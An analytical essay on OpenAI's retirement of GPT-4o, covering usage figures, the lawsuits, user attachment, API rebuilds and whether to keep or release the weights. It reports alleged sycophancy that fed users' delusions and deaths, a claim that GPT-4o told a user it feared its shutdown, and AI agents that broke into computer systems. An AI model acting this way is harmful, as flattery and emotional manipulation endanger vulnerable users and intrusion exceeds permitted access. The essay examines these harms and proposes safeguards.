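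On 29 January 2026, OpenAI gave two main reasons for retiring GPT-4o. First, it had used feedback from GPT-4o's users to improve the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and people could now adjust how warm or enthusiastic ChatGPT sounded. Second, most activity had moved to GPT-5.2, and only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a typical day. The company added that retiring models let it concentrate on the ones most people used, but it didn't mention harm to users.

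OpenAI officials gave another reason in internal meetings, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by The Decoder. They said they found it hard to contain GPT-4o's potential for harmful outcomes and preferred to move users to safer models. This is compatible with the public explanation, since a company may be more willing to remove a risky model once few people use it. But users who hear only that a model is unpopular have no reason to reconsider how they use it, and API customers have no reason to switch quickly. If the report is accurate, OpenAI should have told both groups about the safety concern, even though the families suing it might have used the statement in court.

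OpenAI also didn't say how many people 0.1% represented. The press got its figure of 800,000 by taking 0.1% of the 800 million people who reportedly used ChatGPT each week. But OpenAI was describing the users who chose GPT-4o each day, so daily users may be a better base. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, used an estimate of 100 million daily users and got about 100,000.

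The lower figure could still leave out many people who used GPT-4o less often than daily. If 100,000 people chose it on an average day and each used it only once a week, 700,000 different people would use it over the week. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing how many accounts had used GPT-4o in the previous month.

In a February petition, campaigners also objected to the 0.1% figure. They said ChatGPT had been switching people to GPT-5 automatically for months, so anyone who wanted GPT-4o had to change back by hand, and free users couldn't choose it at all. This is a good reason not to treat the figure as a measure of how many people wanted the model.

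### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

Ten days before GPT-4o left ChatGPT, a San Francisco judge combined twelve lawsuits against OpenAI, including one over Austin Gordon's death. The Decoder and the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted thirteen. The difference is probably Taylor Rose Knowlton's case. In San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), the judge declined to include it because he had no evidence that the lawyers had given proper notice.

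Lawyers for seven of the plaintiffs had asked the court in November 2025 to combine eight cases. Five concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. In the other three, the plaintiffs say they survived delusions that cost them money, damaged their reputations or led to involuntary treatment. The post cautions that the request gives only one side's account. Tech Justice Law Project, which represents some of the plaintiffs, identifies the product in seven of the cases as ChatGPT 4o.

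The plaintiffs argue that ChatGPT's design was unreasonably dangerous and that OpenAI neither tested it properly nor warned people. They object to its flattery, humanlike manner, memory of intimate details and tendency to prolong conversations. OpenAI could have changed some of these features without retraining the model, so the cases could affect how developers keep older models safe as well as how they build new ones.

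One of the twelve is about Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Adams's estate alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions. Soelberg's estate is suing separately in federal court, where a judge ruled in April 2026 that both cases could continue, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The judge reasoned that whether the model caused her death and whether it caused his were separate questions.

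American product liability law traditionally covers products, not services, and OpenAI has described ChatGPT in its filings as a "software based service". National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) calls this potentially decisive. In a similar case against the chatbot company Character.AI, a court treated the chatbot as a product because the claims concerned its design. Courts may also have to decide whether free speech law protects a chatbot's answers.

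KQED reported that the cases were still unresolved at the start of December 2026. Retiring GPT-4o doesn't end them, because they concern past conversations.

Eight states also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 in separate but similar cases, accusing the company of misleading people about ChatGPT's safety and collecting children's data without proper consent. TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* reported that the states want financial penalties and changes to OpenAI's safety practices.

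These cases seem to concern ChatGPT as a whole. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, write that the states cite sycophancy in "some" of the company's models, along with bad medical advice and AI agents that broke into computer systems. Arizona's attorney general calls ChatGPT itself "uniquely sycophantic", according to Fox 10 Phoenix's *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud*. GPT-4o may well be among the models the states mean, but it isn't the main subject of their cases. OpenAI announced GPT-4o's API shutdown on the day they sued, but neither its notice nor these reports connect the two.

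Florida's earlier lawsuit, from June, deals with GPT-4o more directly. The state claims that OpenAI rushed the model's launch to beat Google and that Altman personally overruled safety staff, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*.

### What removal does to attached users

After OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, one Japanese user wrote, "I cried all morning." The comment appears in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study of reactions in Japanese and English. The campaign to keep the model, called Keep4o after its hashtag, has since produced thousands of similar posts that researchers can study.

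*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examines 1,482 posts about GPT-4o. About 27% expressed an attachment to the model, for example as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. Nearly half of the posts about practical reliance also expressed attachment, so a company can't neatly separate users who rely on a model for practical tasks from those who are attached to it.

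*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the campaign as grief over losing an attachment, "not a rational assessment of capability loss". That seems too sweeping, because the same person can grieve and also have a reasonable complaint about losing a tool. Some people in the other study had spent a lot of time fitting GPT-4o into their work, and one called its removal without notice "a huge blow to business".

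Users also reacted to how OpenAI had treated them. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* sorted about 57,000 posts by theme. Roughly 15% were about the company's response and whether people trusted it, slightly more than were about users' own experiences with GPT-4o. Better notice and a clearer explanation might therefore have reduced some of the anger, even among people who would have objected to any removal.

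Posts can't show how people fared after they lost the model, and the people who post are probably not typical users. The Decoder relays accounts of both help and harm. Brandon Estrella, a marketer from Arizona, credits GPT-4o with talking him out of suicide. The Human Line Project, a support group, has collected about 300 cases of delusions linked to chatbots, most of them involving GPT-4o. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist who has an AI companion, feared that the shutdown could lead to suicides.

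One critic quoted by VentureBeat argued that the campaign showed how dangerous GPT-4o was, because it had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement. But people also protest when a company takes away something useful. The strength of the protest shows how much users wanted the model, but a developer needs tests and reports of harm to find out whether it was bad for them.

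Two clinicians discussed users' attachment to chatbots with Quiroz-Gutierrez. Andrew Gerber, a psychiatrist, was not surprised by it, since people also become attached to cars and houses. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, thought a friendly chatbot could help some isolated or neurodivergent people practise social skills. She expected many healthy users to cope with the loss, but said others might grieve as they would for a friend, because they were "losing their support system".

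If Johnson is right, a company should help attached users find other support before retiring the model. It could let them save their conversations, try the replacement alongside the old model and talk to a trained person. A helpline would be especially important in the last days before the shutdown and the first weeks after it. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's staff discussed how to announce the removal respectfully, and that the company published a help page acknowledging that people might feel frustrated or disappointed. But OpenAI chose the day before Valentine's Day, when it could easily have chosen another date, and some people in romantic relationships with their chatbots took the timing as a cruel joke.

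The developer should also test what the old model tells people about its own shutdown. Users who are attached to the model will ask about it, and a sycophantic model may claim to be afraid or in pain because that fits the conversation. GPT-4o allegedly made such a claim to Gordon. The developer could send these questions to a model that answers them more carefully.

The replacement also needs to stay available. OpenAI had used feedback from GPT-4o's users to shape GPT-5.1, but removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, less than four weeks after removing GPT-4o. Anyone who had moved a long-running project or companion to GPT-5.1 had to move it again.

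### GPT-4o rebuilt through the API

Some users responded to the February removal by building their own versions of GPT-4o. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes people setting up software on their computers that used the API, with the original model helping to train the new version. In such a setup, the chat window is on the user's computer, but the model still runs at OpenAI. The user can add old conversations and instructions for it to behave like the companion they knew.

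These users lost ChatGPT's built-in protections, such as break reminders, crisis helplines and age prediction, along with any safety routing that was still running. OpenAI may have applied some filters to their requests, but the person building a companion decides whether to add anything more. Few people would add routing that replaced their companion with another model whenever they became distressed.

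They may also have got a somewhat different model. OpenAI closed "chatgpt-4o-latest", the API name for the version used in ChatGPT, four days after it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The remaining text snapshots were all from 2024, before the updates that OpenAI found too sycophantic. An older snapshot might therefore flatter people less, although instructions to be devoted and affectionate could easily undo that.

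These people will lose GPT-4o again when OpenAI removes it from the API in January 2027. OpenAI emails the customers who use a model, so someone with their own API account should hear about it. Someone who pays for a companion app may not hear unless the app's maker passes on the message.

OpenAI closed the better-protected route to GPT-4o first and left the less-protected one, the API, open for 11 months longer. It had a good reason to wait, since ending API access in February would have broken many ordinary products. But if the goal was to move vulnerable people to safer models, some of the most determined users could keep using GPT-4o through the API. OpenAI could have kept the API open for established business customers while requiring companion apps to add protections or stop using GPT-4o.

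### Keeping or releasing the weights

Keep4o campaigners have gradually asked for less. A petition to keep GPT-4o in ChatGPT and the API had 23,930 signatures by 11 October 2026, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). A later petition, which asked OpenAI to release the model's weights for non-commercial research, had 472 signatures.

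In July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group called for the March 2025 version to be released under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. An October proposal asked only for the trained model, not the data or methods behind it. Its author compared this to keeping a finished dish without asking for the recipe. OpenAI hadn't responded to the campaigners, according to 量子位.

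The coalition argues that GPT-4o is safe to release because OpenAI rated it low risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy in 2024. Release would also let outside researchers study how the model encourages delusions without relying on a company to tell them which snapshot they were testing. Users would no longer lose a companion because one company changed its products.

But those ratings come from August 2024, and the coalition wants a version from March 2025, after OpenAI had updated the model. If the coalition means the late-March version that OpenAI restored after the sycophancy episode, it is asking for a model that was still too flattering. The 2024 system card also rated the persuasiveness of GPT-4o's writing just inside the medium range, and persuasiveness seems more relevant to emotional harm than skill at hacking.

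Once people have downloaded the weights, OpenAI also can't withdraw them, make everyone use a filter or find out which users are in trouble. Anyone could retrain the model to be more affectionate or less likely to refuse. For GPT-4o, the case against full release is stronger. OpenAI could instead give researchers supervised access to the weights, which would provide much of the scientific benefit without making the model available to new companion apps.

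Preserving the weights privately is easier to defend. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it had released publicly or used widely inside the company for at least as long as the company exists. Before retiring a model, the company also interviews it about its development and use, and records the answers. The July coalition has asked OpenAI to at least promise not to delete GPT-4o.

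Storing a retired model lets a developer run new safety tests years later or investigate a harm discovered after the shutdown. Experts in a lawsuit could also replay a disputed conversation. The developer must keep the instructions, filters and software used with the model for these purposes, since the weights alone won't reproduce what a user saw.

The main safety argument against preserving a model's weights is that someone could steal them, which deletion would prevent. This matters more for a model with dangerous hacking or biology skills than for GPT-4o. Preservation also means the model could return, which may encourage some people to wait for a companion that never comes back. A developer can reduce this problem by saying clearly whether it plans to offer the model again.

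### A retirement sequence

The order matters, because people leaving one product will look for the model elsewhere.

| Step | The choice | What should decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Give the reason | Mention safety concerns, or only cost and low use | Users and customers need to know about a risk to judge how fast to leave |
| Limit new use | Close the model to all newcomers, or only to some kinds of app | If the harm is emotional, companion apps should close first |
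| Choose a replacement | One model for everyone, or different ones for different uses | Its results on the remaining users' needs and risks, and its own closing date |
| Set the date | Days, weeks or months | How serious the harm is, whether filters can contain it and how long customers need for testing |
| Protect people during the notice period | Keep the existing safeguards, or add stricter ones | How vulnerable the remaining users are, and what the model tells them about its shutdown |
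| Tell people | A public post, or direct messages as well | Whether app makers will pass the news on to their users |
| Close each route | All on one day, or one after another | Whether people could move to a route with weaker protections |
| Deal with the weights | Delete, store, share with researchers or release | The risk of theft or misuse, and the need for later tests and evidence |
| Follow up | Weeks or months of extra support | Reports of distress, and signs that people have moved to rebuilt versions |
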